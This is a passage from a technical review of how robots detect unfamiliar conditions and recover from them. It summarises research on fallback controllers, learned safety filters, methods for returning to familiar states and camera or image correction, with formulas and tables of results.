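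The results are good, but the test favoured the method in some ways. The calibration and test runs came from the same mixture of weather and light, so the term for changed conditions was zero. The result is therefore little evidence of how the method would perform in weather missing from the calibration runs. The fallback was also easy, because the aircraft could stop on an empty simulated runway without obstructing other traffic. The drone simulations required planning a harder escape, but the team gave those drones a perfect monitor.

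### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof assumes that the fallback measurement is always exact. That is reasonable for a drone's tilt sensor when rain blurs the camera, but an electrical fault could affect both. The household robot's wheel encoders would meet the assumption in a dark kitchen but not on a wet floor, where the wheels can slip. Designers can allow for small known errors by treating them as extra disturbance, which requires wider safety margins. If they can't predict which sensors will keep working, they need cross-checks that identify a faulty one and a separate fallback for each combination of failures they want to cover.

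Another assumption is that the designers know how the robot moves and how strong the disturbances can be. A drone with a damaged rotor may not be able to follow its planned landing path. This is a serious gap, because worn or damaged hardware is a common kind of distribution shift. The model also has to account for people and other vehicles, since a landing spot beside the road becomes unsafe if somebody parks there.

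The need for calibration data is the most awkward condition. To guarantee timely alarms in snow, the engineers need faults recorded in snow, but an OOD detector is most useful in conditions that nobody has recorded. Sinha and colleagues have a more limited use in mind, in which a company trains an aircraft on American runways and makes some trial runs in Europe before operating it there. In completely unexpected conditions, D could be anywhere up to 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing, although the alarm might still work and the fallback plan would still exist.

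If the engineers have data from the new conditions, they could also retrain the network. Sinha and colleagues reply that calibration needs far less data, 100 runs compared with 40,000 images. This comparison favors their method, since each run contains many images and the engineers need to know the aircraft's true state throughout each run to find the first fault. Still, at one planning step a second, 100 runs contain only a few thousand images. But retraining would offer more, because a retrained network might let the aircraft keep taxiing in the rain, while a calibrated alarm only makes it stop in time.

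The paired plans are still useful without data to calibrate the alarm. A person or a different monitor could trigger the fallback just as well. Calibration only provides a figure for how often the trigger will fail.

### When may the nominal controller take over again?

Once a robot running Fallback-Safe MPC starts its fallback, it never returns to the nominal controller. The drone lands in the field and stays there until someone collects it. Sinha and colleagues leave resuming nominal control to future work, because their statistical guarantee covers only the first fault in each run.

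Older Simplex systems do hand control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set, from latched ones, which wait for a specific release condition. An immediate return can cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the two controllers because the backup brings the machine just inside the safe set's boundary and the complex controller takes it out again. Switching between two controllers that are each stable can even make the machine unstable.

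One remedy is to make the condition for returning to the complex controller stricter than the condition for switching to the backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) measures the machine's state with a number that is 0 at the centre of the safe region and c at its edge. The complex controller regains control only when this number falls to αc, where α is a fraction. If α is 0.5, the backup must bring the number down to c/2. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a dwell time, a minimum time for which the backup stays in control so that the machine can settle.

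These rules work when the problem is the robot's position or speed, but an OOD alarm usually concerns the robot's information. A drone that has landed in a field is as safe as it can be, but its vision network may still be unreliable. Its anomaly score may not reveal this, because the score could be normal when the camera points at grass, even if the rain that caused the alarm continues.

The household robot could get stuck in a loop for this reason. It enters the dark kitchen, the alarm sounds, and it backs out into the lit living room. There its score drops from 9.4 to 2, well below the threshold, and stays low for as long as the robot waits. If a low score were enough to allow a return, the robot would keep going back to the kitchen. If the alarm had an independent 5% chance of missing each entry, the chance of at least one miss would reach 40% after ten attempts.

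A sensible release condition would depend on the cause of the alarm. The robot could wait until the kitchen light is on, take another route, or ask its owner. If it can't identify the cause, a latched fallback is safer, but someone then has to restart the robot.

Preventing unnecessary fallbacks would reduce the number of returns. In most Simplex designs, the simple component does nothing to help the complex one except take over from it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the two cooperate in perception, so the complex, learned component can use information from the simple safety component. The paper recommends that the components use different algorithms or sensors, because two copies of the same network tend to make the same mistakes.

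### Learning a filter from images

Fallback-Safe MPC needs equations for how the robot moves and a definition of its safe states. Engineers can supply both for a drone, but it is hard to write equations for a tower of wooden blocks about to fall. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* presents UNISafe, a safety filter for a robot arm, learned from recorded images and actions.

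UNISafe's world model compresses each image to a short list of numbers z and predicts how z will change after an action. A classifier trained on labelled recordings gives each z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if something has gone wrong, such as a fallen block. From these the filter learns a safety value

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over the actions the robot could take. V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If V is negative, the model predicts a failure that no action can prevent. The filter lets an action through if the value of the resulting state is above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it has learned.

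A world model can be badly wrong about events outside its training data. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid an area that the data did not cover. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place if it drove in, so an ordinary learned filter would have classified the move as safe.

To deal with this, UNISafe measures how much its ensemble of networks disagrees about the next z, after subtracting the randomness each network expects. If the disagreement passes a threshold, the filter counts the predicted step as a failure, as it would a fallen block. It therefore steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations several steps ahead, while an OOD detector would raise an alarm only once the robot reached them.

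The threshold strongly affects how many unsafe states a filter recognises. The team trained one filter for the simulated car on 1,000 safe runs, none of which entered the forbidden area. It recognised 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when they raised the threshold by 0.3.

The main simulated test was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The team tried each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

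| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Avoids unfamiliar steps only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Avoids both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Avoids both, without subtracting randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, and neither kind of avoidance did nearly as well alone. But it completed barely more tasks than the filter that avoided only unfamiliar steps. In most of the attempts where it prevented a failure, the robot ran out of time instead. That is worthwhile if a failure would break something, but not if the robot would only have to restack three blocks. UNISafe also overrode more than a third of the robot's actions. The last row shows that much more caution can make a filter only slightly safer.

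The team also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player pulls blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained it on 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter that avoided only known failures. When a person steered the arm, UNISafe let them tilt and pull blocks freely until a movement became risky.

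UNISafe has no safety theorem like that of Fallback-Safe MPC. Its calibration limits how often it flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, but its safety value is a learned approximation. One robot in five still failed the block task. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected changes the camera's view.

That last assumption excludes the dark kitchen. A filter like UNISafe can stop a robot from pulling a block in a way it has never tried, because the robot's own action would cause the unfamiliar situation, but it can't stop someone from switching off the light. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about weather, which a robot can't avoid by choosing its actions more carefully. Additional tests of UNISafe suggest that its disagreement score can also help detect such changes, but the robot would then need a fallback that doesn't depend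 on the world model, such as a stop it had planned while it could still see.

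## How can a robot find its way back to situations it knows?

A planned stop keeps the household robot safe but leaves the cup undelivered. To resume the delivery, the robot must recover, and many recovery methods treat familiar states as a target. When the alarm sounds, the robot moves to make its inputs more like its training data. Once they are similar enough, the nominal controller takes over again. For example, if the robot has swung its arm so far that its camera no longer shows the counter, it could move the arm back until the view resembles one from training.

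This gives the anomaly score a second use, because the robot also has to work out which action would lower it.

### What successful demonstrations leave out

Behaviour cloning usually trains a robot only on successful runs, which contain no examples of returning to a familiar situation. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) describes learning recovery from such data as ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine how the robot should recover. DAgger's expert labels would supply the missing examples, but providing them takes a lot of the expert's time.

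The robot's own clumsy attempts are easier to collect, but a policy can't simply imitate them. In *Latent Policy Barrier*, Sun and Song (2025) let half-trained versions of a policy attempt a task and added the recordings to the demonstrations. Success rates fell on all five simulated benchmarks, including from 68% to 60% on one where two arms pass a hammer between them.

A robot can also use the same recordings to learn how its actions change the scene, because a clumsy action shows its consequences just as well as a skilful one does. It can then choose actions that lead back to familiar states. When the way back is a simple movement through space, the robot may need even less data.

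### Moving towards denser data

*Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) estimates a density ρ, which is high where the demonstrations often passed and low elsewhere. To return to familiar situations, the robot arm moves along the gradient ∇ρ, the direction in which ρ rises fastest.

The difficulty is that the robot's input is an image. A gradient computed on pixels describes how the pixels should change, which doesn't tell the arm where to move. The team therefore trained an encoder E that turns each image into three numbers satisfying

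E(s′) = E(s) + a

Here s is the image before a movement a, and s′ is the image after it. If the arm moves 2 centimetres to the left, the three numbers change by exactly that movement, so a direction in the encoder's output is also a direction for the arm. The recovery action is

a = η∇ρ(E(s))

where η sets the step size. The robot carries out a weighted average of this action and the nominal policy's action, and the recovery action gets more weight as the density falls. The encoder needed no recordings of failures. It learned from six recordings, 1,741 steps in total, of the arm moving around its workspace.

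In tests, a real robot arm handling a small plastic cylinder could return and finish its task after someone pushed the arm off course, which behaviour cloning alone could not do. But the encoder works only while the surroundings match those in the recordings. If someone turned off the lights, its output would probably no longer match the arm's true position, and the gradient could point in any direction.

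The gradient is also very weak far from familiar states, where the robot needs it most. Suppose the density along one direction is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The slope 10 centimetres from the centre is about 30,000 times steeper than the slope at 50 centimetres, so a robot that scales its steps to the slope would hardly move at the farther point. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) keeps the direction of the gradient but takes larger steps where the slope is gentler.

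They also apply the idea to objects. A robot's arm may be in an ordinary position while the bottle it should pick up stands on a part of the table that no demonstration covered. Their system represents the object by points attached to it, called keypoints, and estimates where those points usually were in the demonstrations. It then plans a path to bring the object back there. A second policy, the keypoint inverse policy, converts this path into arm movements.

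This second policy learns from the original demonstrations, but it also works in areas they did not cover because it uses coordinates centred on the object. Pushing a block from its left side is the same movement relative to the block wherever the block is, so demonstrations on one half of the tabletop also teach the robot to push blocks on the other half. The table shows how often the robot completed each task when the object started in a familiar or an unfamiliar area.

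| Task | Familiar area, policy alone | Unfamiliar area, policy alone | Unfamiliar area, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block (simulated) | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Put a square part on a peg (simulated) | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| Put a bottle on a plate (real) | 60% | 0% | 70% |

On the bottle task, the robot did better from unfamiliar places with recovery than it did from familiar places with the policy alone. Gao and colleagues say this is probably because the recovery moves the bottle to where the demonstrations are densest. The recoveries can also become training data. After the team added recordings from 100 unfamiliar starts, the ordinary policy by itself completed 80% of the block runs and 76% of the peg runs from the unfamiliar area, and it did no worse in the familiar area.

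These gains are large, but only the object's position was unfamiliar. The method also needs a rigid object, a model of its shape, and software that can find the object's position and orientation in the camera image. In a dark kitchen, both that software and the policy would fail.

### Practising the way back

A walking robot that has fallen on its back has to learn a new skill, turning over, because it can't return to familiar states by moving straight towards them. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) studied this in *SeRO* with four simulated walkers. They ended each training episode when the walker fell, so no walker learned what to do on the ground. Then they placed the trained walkers upside down or lying flat. A four-legged walker's average reward fell from 5,555 to about 1.

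SeRO retrains the walker, with a reward for approaching familiar states. To measure unfamiliarity, it runs part of the policy's network several times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and takes the variance of each output. Dividing each variance by the largest value seen in training gives numbers uᵢ between 0 and 1, which SeRO combines into a distance

d = Σ uᵢ² / Σ uᵢ

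If one output has u = 0.9 and another has u = 0.1, d is 0.82, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. A few familiar-looking outputs therefore don't lower d much when another is very unfamiliar. The walker gets the ordinary reward for walking in familiar states and a reward that increases as d falls in unfamiliar ones. Another training term keeps the policy close to its original behaviour wherever d is small, so that it doesn't lose the ability to walk as it learns to turn over.

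With SeRO, all four walkers regained their original performance. Retraining with only the ordinary walking reward failed every time, and the four-legged walker learned to move along without righting itself. Giving no reward until the walker got up worked less well than SeRO, and failed completely for a walker that rarely got up by chance.

Kim and colleagues included only positions from which the walker could physically get up. Retraining also takes thousands of steps of trial and error, which is acceptable in a simulator but of little use to a robot that has just fallen in a home.

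Latent Policy Barrier moves the practice to before deployment. Its nominal controller is a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement over many small steps. Sun and Song train this policy only on good demonstrations and use the clumsy attempts to train a separate world model.

While the robot works, the system computes an anomaly score, which is the squared distance from the current image's features to the nearest ones in the demonstrations. If the score passes a threshold, the system leaves the policy unchanged but adjusts the last few refinement steps so that the predicted future image is closer to a demonstration.

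This raised the success rate on the hammer task from 68% to 85%, and on hanging up a tool from 27% to 39%. Some of the gain came from more data, since retraining the policy on only the successful attempts reached 79% and 29%. On a real arm threading a belt around two pulleys, Sun and Song raised successes from 22 to 30 out of 40 runs.

The choice of features matters, because the robot now acts on the score. With features from an autoencoder instead of the policy's own, success at putting a square part on a peg fell to 47%, below the 56% that the policy achieved without steering. A threshold that is too low can also stall the task, because the robot puts too much effort into staying near the demonstrations. Sun and Song acknowledge that their method corrects only small, short-lived deviations.

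*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for completing the task with a reward for low anomaly scores, because a robot that only seeks familiar states could stay in them without finishing its task. The system learns a Q-function from practice runs. This function estimates the total future reward that would follow an action, so an action that looks harmless now but soon leads to a loose grip gets a low value. The gradient of this estimate then steers the policy's refinement steps.

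Gupta and colleagues tested GUARD on four simulated tasks for a robot hand, including hammering a nail and opening a door. They repeated the tests with random noise added to the robot's actions.

| Method | Average success | With noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 60% | 41% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 64% | 47% |
| Task reward only | 66% | 50% |
| Lower the anomaly score immediately | 72% | 52% |
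| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

The third and fourth rows show that neither part achieves much alone. Latent Policy Barrier gained far less here than in its own tests, possibly because contact between fingers and objects is hard for a world model to predict. GUARD also needs much more practice, with 800 recorded runs and 3,600 further attempts for each simulated task.

GUARD had mixed results on a real robot hand holding a screwdriver. The team did all the training in simulation, then made 20 attempts at each task. GUARD raised success from 20% to 60% at spinning the screwdriver and from 70% to 95% at turning it upright with the palm facing down. With the palm facing up, it lowered success from 30% to 10%. On the real hand, the screwdriver often twisted partway through the palm-up movement, which rarely happened in simulation, so the Q-function probably never learned to account for it.

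### Backing up, turning and starting again

Engineers can also write the recovery by hand. InFeR uses a hand-written recovery for robots that navigate by camera, but it first locates the unfamiliar part of the image.

Wang and colleagues retrain the navigation policy so that the features of familiar images stay close to a standard bell curve. An unfamiliar image tends to produce features far from that curve, and the gap is the anomaly score. Grad-CAM then traces the score back to the regions of the image that raised it. If the unfamiliar region is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise the robot retraces its path by replaying its recent actions in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and calls for help.

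The team tested a four-legged robot on four problems, running 20 trials of each. For comparison, they also let the robot choose its manoeuvres at random.

| Problem | Desired outcome | InFeR | Random manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | Call for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Call for help | 95% | 75% |
| Clutter with a way out | Recover | 75% | 55% |
| Person or object suddenly close | Recover | 85% | 55% |

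Knowing the location of the unfamiliar region clearly helped, except with black images, where every direction looks the same. InFeR also took the robot along a 300-metre route through an indoor plaza and a park without human intervention, although the robot got stuck in clutter and in a corner and headed for a railing along the way. This was a good demonstration, but it covered only one route.

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) uses even simpler manoeuvres and doesn't try to locate the problem. When the detector raises an alarm, the robot pauses for four or five seconds. If the alarm persists, it shifts its arm by about 2 centimetres. If that fails too, it moves to a new starting position, chosen to resemble 45 positions from which it had succeeded before, and begins again.

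In the test, a robot arm reached for a door handle while people blocked the view or otherwise interfered. The policy alone failed all 20 runs, but with the three manoeuvres it succeeded in 15. Pausing worked in 3 of 48 attempts, shifting the arm in 3 of 45, and starting again in 9 of 42. Starting again looks best even though the robot tried it only after the other two had failed.

A second test gave weaker evidence. A general-purpose policy had to put a plastic apple in a bowl while people covered the camera, moved the bowl or turned it upside down. The manoeuvres raised success from 48% to 60%, which is only three more successes in 25 runs.

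Many of the attempts were responses to false alarms. On a separate set of images from the door task, the detector caught 82% of the anomalous ones, and 74% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about 28 false alarms among 371 normal images, or roughly one a second at the detector's speed of 15 images a second. Many came from motion blur, so the robot's movement could set off a recovery it didn't need. A short pause after a false alarm loses little time, but a restart loses the progress made so far. Missed anomalies were worse because they led to most of the remaining failures on the door task, in which the arm hit the handle.

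### When there is nowhere to return to

All these methods work by changing the position of the robot or of something it can move. Gao and colleagues point out that if everything in the environment returned to its training conditions, the images would become familiar again too, but that restoring everything at once is hard. The limit is easier to see if the robot's input is written as

o = h(r, w)

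where r is the part of the situation that the robot can change, such as its position, and w is everything else, such as the weather. Returning can work only if the robot can reach some r for which h(r, w) is familiar.

If the robot's own errors led it to an unfamiliar state, w is still as it was in training. Familiar states therefore still exist, and the robot was probably in one a moment ago. It can often return to one, but not always, because some errors, such as dropping a cup, can't be undone.

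If the world has changed, the robot may have no familiar state to return to. When a power cut darkens the whole house, the household robot's camera images will be dark wherever it goes. It would have to restore the light, alter the image, or switch to a fallback behavior.

The original example lies between these cases because the world has changed, but only in the dark kitchen. The robot can return to familiar inputs by backing into the living room. So the cause of the unfamiliarity is only a clue to whether the robot can still reach a familiar state. Returning doesn't get the cup delivered, though, because the kitchen is still dark.

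Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Interactive Diffusion Policy*. They state that in all the earlier remedies they list, including DAgger and Latent Policy Barrier, the unfamiliar state comes from the policy's own error. This does not hold for everything on their list, which includes Sentinel, a monitor tested with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but it fairly describes the data that Latent Policy Barrier learns from.

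A robot arm can also get lost after avoiding a collision. In one experiment, sensors on the arm detected an approaching person or object, and a controller bent the arm's path to avoid it. Once the obstacle had gone, the arm was in a position that no demonstration covered. From eight such positions, with ten attempts at each, the policy alone finished its task 25.0% of the time. Adding Latent Policy Barrier, trained on the policy's own clumsy attempts, raised the success rate to 63.8%. Training Latent Policy Barrier on recordings of real avoidance movements, with a person guiding the arm back when it got stuck, raised the rate to 91.3%.

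These results show that a robot learns to return better when it trains on the kind of disturbance it will meet. They give much less support to the claim that a robot can't return to a familiar situation when the world has changed. In these trials the obstacle was already gone, so w was back to normal and only the arm's position was unfamiliar. Son and colleagues didn't test a lasting change, such as new lighting.

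The assumptions behind the other methods are better evidence. The method from Reichlin and colleagues requires an unchanged scene, and InFeR's designers count black images as a problem the robot can't solve alone. In the apple test by Santhanam and colleagues, people removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, so the robot only had to outlast it. Gupta and colleagues warn that GUARD may fail if a change in the environment makes previously normal states look anomalous. But none of these experiments compares the two causes directly, so the distinction rests more on the logic of the methods than on measured success rates.

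### Familiar states can be dangerous

A familiar state can still be unsafe. A demonstrator may have worked skillfully close to a hot stove, where a small error would have been dangerous. The way back can be dangerous too, because a density gradient points towards familiar positions even if a shelf or a child is in between.

One reply is that the demonstrations were successful, so someone has at least passed through the familiar states without harm. This is reasonable for a slow arm at an empty table, but much weaker when the danger depends on something that barely affects the anomaly score, such as how full the cup is.

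A better reply is to learn about danger directly. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give the robot examples of what it must avoid, such as hitting a wall, before it starts to learn its task. From these the robot learns a safety critic, which estimates the risk Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the robot is already violating a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later violations less weight. If the task policy proposes an action whose risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy trained to reduce Q acts instead.

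Suppose γ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3. If a violation is certain in ten steps, Q is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the recovery policy takes over. If it is twelve steps away, Q is about 0.28, and the task policy keeps control for now. The choice depends on whether Q exceeds the threshold, not on how familiar the situation is.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods in six simulated settings and on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and three times better on the real robot, on a measure that weighs successes against violations.

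Training a safety critic requires someone to record violations. Santhanam and colleagues rejected a learned critic because examples of many different failures are hard to collect. A critic trained on collisions with walls may also fail to recognize the danger of stairs.

A robot can get some protection without such data by keeping collision avoidance separate from recovery. Son and colleagues run their avoidance controller at every step, including while the arm is returning to familiar states. The recovery method proposes where to go, and the avoidance controller bends the path around anything the arm's sensors detect. This addresses collisions but not other dangers, such as spilling hot tea.

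### Meeting the same obstacle again

A robot that returns to a familiar state and resumes the same policy may repeat the mistake that got it into trouble. InFeR's robot sometimes did this in cluttered spaces because its image analysis marked the wrong region as unfamiliar, so it went back to the place it had just left. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the robot a memory or averaging the image analysis over time.

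Restarting from a slightly different position is a simpler remedy, and the results on the door task suggest that it often helps. If each restart succeeded independently at the observed rate of 9 in 42, five restarts would give about a 70% chance of at least one success. But if the door handle is permanently covered, every restart will fail. Santhanam and colleagues therefore count recovery actions towards the time limit for the whole task, so the robot can't keep restarting endlessly.

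A robot that is still learning can change its policy instead, but what it learns depends on which action its training data record. Suppose the task policy proposes reaching past a glass, and the recovery policy pulls the arm back. If the data record only the action the robot carried out, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes the reach, and it may keep proposing it. To avoid this, Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) records the outcome under the proposed action. The task policy then learns that proposing the reach brings no progress because the recovery policy pulls the arm back, which can lead it to try something else.

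This remedy works only while training continues, but many deployed robots run a fixed policy. Such a robot needs at least a record of where it got stuck and a limit on how many times it tries again. When it reaches the limit, it should fall back or call for help, as InFeR's robot does.

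## Can a robot make the unfamiliar input familiar?

A robot that can't return to a familiar state can stay where it is and change what its policy receives, or change the policy. If a power cut darkens the whole house, the household robot could switch on a lamp of its own, lengthen its camera's exposure, brighten the recorded image, or learn to work from dark images. Each option changes a different part of the chain from the room to the robot's next action:

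a = π(f(h(r, w)))

As before, h(r, w) is the image from the robot's sensor, where r is the robot's position and w is the rest of the world. Any processing of that image is f, and the policy is π. Returning to known states changes r, turning on a lamp changes w, adjusting the camera settings changes h, image processing changes f, and further training changes π.

In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) argue for correcting the input because a network that only abstains leaves the machine inactive, which is a poor outcome when nobody is there to help. However, some corrections only make the input look normal, without giving the robot the information it lacked.

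### Brightening a black image

Suppose the kitchen is very dim but not completely dark. A camera pixel showing the counter collects 6 photons (particles of light) on average, and one showing the floor collects 4. Photon counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average, here 2 to 2.4, so the robot can't reliably tell the counter from the floor using a single pixel. If software multiplies every count by 25, the averages become 150 and 100 and the image has normal brightness. But the random variation is also multiplied by 25, to between 50 and 61, so the two surfaces are as hard to tell apart as before.

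If the camera instead collects light for 25 times as long, the averages again become 150 and 100, but the variation is only 10 to 12, so the counter stands out. However, the exposure increases from a fiftieth of a second to half a second. At its usual speed, the robot would roll 25 centimetres in that time and blur the image, so it has to stand still.

In complete darkness, both pixels collect no light and neither method helps. Software can make better use of a few photons, for example by averaging neighbouring pixels. But if two scenes produce the same image, a program that receives only that image can't tell them apart. A program trained on images of kitchens could turn a black image into a convincing kitchen, but the position of the counter would be a guess. An OOD detector might classify the generated image as familiar because it resembles the training data, and the alarm would then stop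 even though the robot still couldn't see.

The detector is more likely to accept a useless image if the robot tries many corrections and keeps the one with the lowest anomaly score. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts 5% of useless images. With 20 independent corrections, the chance that it accepts at least one is 64%. Corrections of the same scene aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but the score becomes a less reliable warning once the robot is trying to lower it.

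### Switching on a light

A lamp addresses darkness directly by adding the missing light. Trying a lamp on the household robot's own body is much safer than trying the wall switch. If the image brightens, darkness was probably the cause, and the robot can then look for the wall switch.

If a robot turns on a lamp, the new image may still be unfamiliar, since a lamp near the floor casts different shadows from a ceiling light. *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) therefore treats lighting as something to control, not just turn on.

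### Adjusting the camera

Most cameras already adjust their exposure automatically. This probably explains why the four policies in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* did about equally well in normal and dim light, with 20 and 19 successes in 40 runs. The experiment didn't compare these results with runs at a locked exposure, so it doesn't prove this.

Automatic adjustment can also create a shift if the training images came from a camera with fixed settings. *LEGS* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot's successes fell from 23 to 18 in 60 runs when its camera was switched from fixed to automatic settings, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

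Auto-exposure struggles when a scene contains both deep shadow and glare. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision*, let a robot choose its camera settings by how familiar the resulting image was. They measured familiarity with a normalising flow, a network that reversibly maps image features x onto a bell curve. The density of x is then

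p(x) = p_u(T(x)) |det J_T(x)|

where T is the mapping, p_u is the density of the bell curve, and the last factor corrects for how much T stretches or squeezes the space around x. The robot tried 200 combinations of settings such as exposure, gain and contrast, and kept the one with the highest density.

In 13 difficult scenes, this raised an object detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, by an average of 3.9 percentage points over the camera's default settings. The score changed little in most scenes. It was clearly worse in one, where it fell by 10.6 points, and the largest gain was 34.9 points.

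A single score for the whole image is a poor guide when a bright lamp makes part of the scene unreadable at any setting. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2024), in *Making the Flow Glow*, therefore calculate a score for each pixel:

|∂p/∂i|

The slope at pixel i is the size of the change in density per small change in that pixel's value. Familiar regions should lie near a peak of the density, where the slope is small. The object detector proposes boxes that may contain objects, and the robot searches for the camera settings that give the lowest average slope inside those boxes. If there are no boxes, it averages over the whole image.

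The reasoning has a gap. A density is also nearly flat far from its peak, so a very strange region could have a small slope too. The supporting evidence is moderate. In a standard test with two common object detectors, the slope averaged about 20% lower in correct boxes than in incorrect ones.

For the main experiment, the team darkened a laboratory and pointed a strong light upwards from a cluttered table. A robot arm photographed the table from 83 positions, and the same object detector processed every image.

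| Camera settings | Correct detections |
|---|---|
| Default | 45 |
| Automatic exposure and white balance | 42 |
| Highest density for the whole image | 71 |
| Lowest slope inside the boxes | 114 |

The new method found 60% more objects than the earlier one. But the table held eight kinds of target object, so if one of each was in view every time, there were 664 chances to detect an object, and even the best method succeeded in only 17% of them. No method ever detected the apple or the computer mouse, which lay close to the light. The search is slow because the camera must take a new photograph for every combination it tries. At ten photographs a second, trying 200 combinations would take 20 seconds.

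*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster system called Lens, which photographs a scene with up to 27 combinations of settings and keeps the image on which a classifier is most confident. In tests with 12 classifiers on objects under six kinds of lighting, average accuracy was 34.2% with automatic exposure and 59.8% with Lens. The best single fixed setting reached 58.3%, so most of the gain came from avoiding automatic exposure, although the team could identify this setting only from the test results. Taking all 27 photographs took 2.41 seconds. Using only the 18 quickest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds, but lowered one small classifier's accuracy from 39.6% to 31.4%.

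Baek and colleagues also tried choosing the image with the lowest anomaly score, as the flow methods do in effect. On a second set of photographs, one classifier reached 47% to 53% accuracy with four anomaly scores, compared with 74% when Lens used confidence. They didn't test a normalising flow, so this doesn't refute *Making the Flow Glow*, but it casts doubt on familiarity as a measure of image quality. Earlier evidence showed that confidence is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity, but Lens uses it only to rank images of the same scene. Baek and colleagues warn that an overconfident classifier could still mislead the system.

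Other systems set the exposure before the next image is taken. *JOCA* (2025) predicts the exposure time and gain for the next image from the current one, and uses camera hardware optimised for the same task. *Efficient Camera Exposure Control for Visual Odometry via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a controller that lowers the exposure when it predicts that the image is about to become too bright. Acting early matters because later processing cannot restore the detail lost in an overexposed pixel. The household robot would need something similar when it leaves the dark kitchen with a long exposure still set.

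A robot can also switch to another sensor, but its policy has to be able to use the new data. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) describes a policy that accepts different numbers of cameras in different positions. Moving the cameras lowered its success rate by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 16.0 for π0.5, a widely used policy. Extra cameras would help if a sticker covered one lens, but in a dark house the robot would need a sensor that works without light.

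### Correcting the image

When a robot can't improve the image at the source, software can try to undo the damage. Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DC4L*, describe a system called SuperStAR, which applies a sequence of corrections before an image reaches a classifier. The corrections must be meaning-preserving, which they define as

C\*(x) = C\*(T(x))

where C\* gives the correct label and T is the correction. Removing speckles from a photograph of a cat, for example, should leave a photograph of a cat.

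SuperStAR reduces a batch of affected images to three numbers, for average brightness, contrast and disorder. A policy trained by reinforcement learning uses those numbers to choose among four ways to remove noise, three ways to even out contrast, and doing nothing. It can apply up to five corrections in a row. Its reward is higher when the batch is closer to a set of clean images, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other. A penalty discourages large changes to the images.

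SuperStAR separately checks for kinds of damage where a smaller distance is unlikely to mean better accuracy. If it finds one, it leaves the images unchanged.

The team tested SuperStAR on a standard collection of artificially damaged photographs. The largest gain was on shot noise, which imitates the random variation in photon counts. The corrections raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 28.6% to 42.8%. Its accuracy on clean images was 74.5%, so they restored just under a third of the accuracy lost to the noise. SuperStAR took no action on blur or fog, and it lowered accuracy on snow by about one percentage point. On fog, one of its own contrast corrections would have raised another classifier's accuracy by about four points.

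A classifier trained on artificially varied images did better, scoring 58.2% on shot noise without any correction. Combining correction with a classifier trained on even more varied images gave the best result, 62.4%.

Lin and colleagues also prove that a shift can't raise the classifier's error rate by more than the total variation distance between the corrected images and the familiar ones. In this result, an answer is correct if it matches the corrected image, even if the correction changed what the image shows. Suppose a program replaced every camera image with a random training photograph. The distance would be zero and the classifier would be as accurate as before on those photographs, but its answers would have nothing to do with the robot's surroundings. The requirement that corrections preserve meaning rules this out. But a robot can't check that requirement directly without already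 knowing the right answer, so designers have to rely on mild corrections that they have tested.

SuperStAR also has to wait for a batch of damaged images before it can act. Waiting is reasonable in snow, which lasts for a while, but a robot moving towards a step may not have time.

### Borrowing a familiar scene

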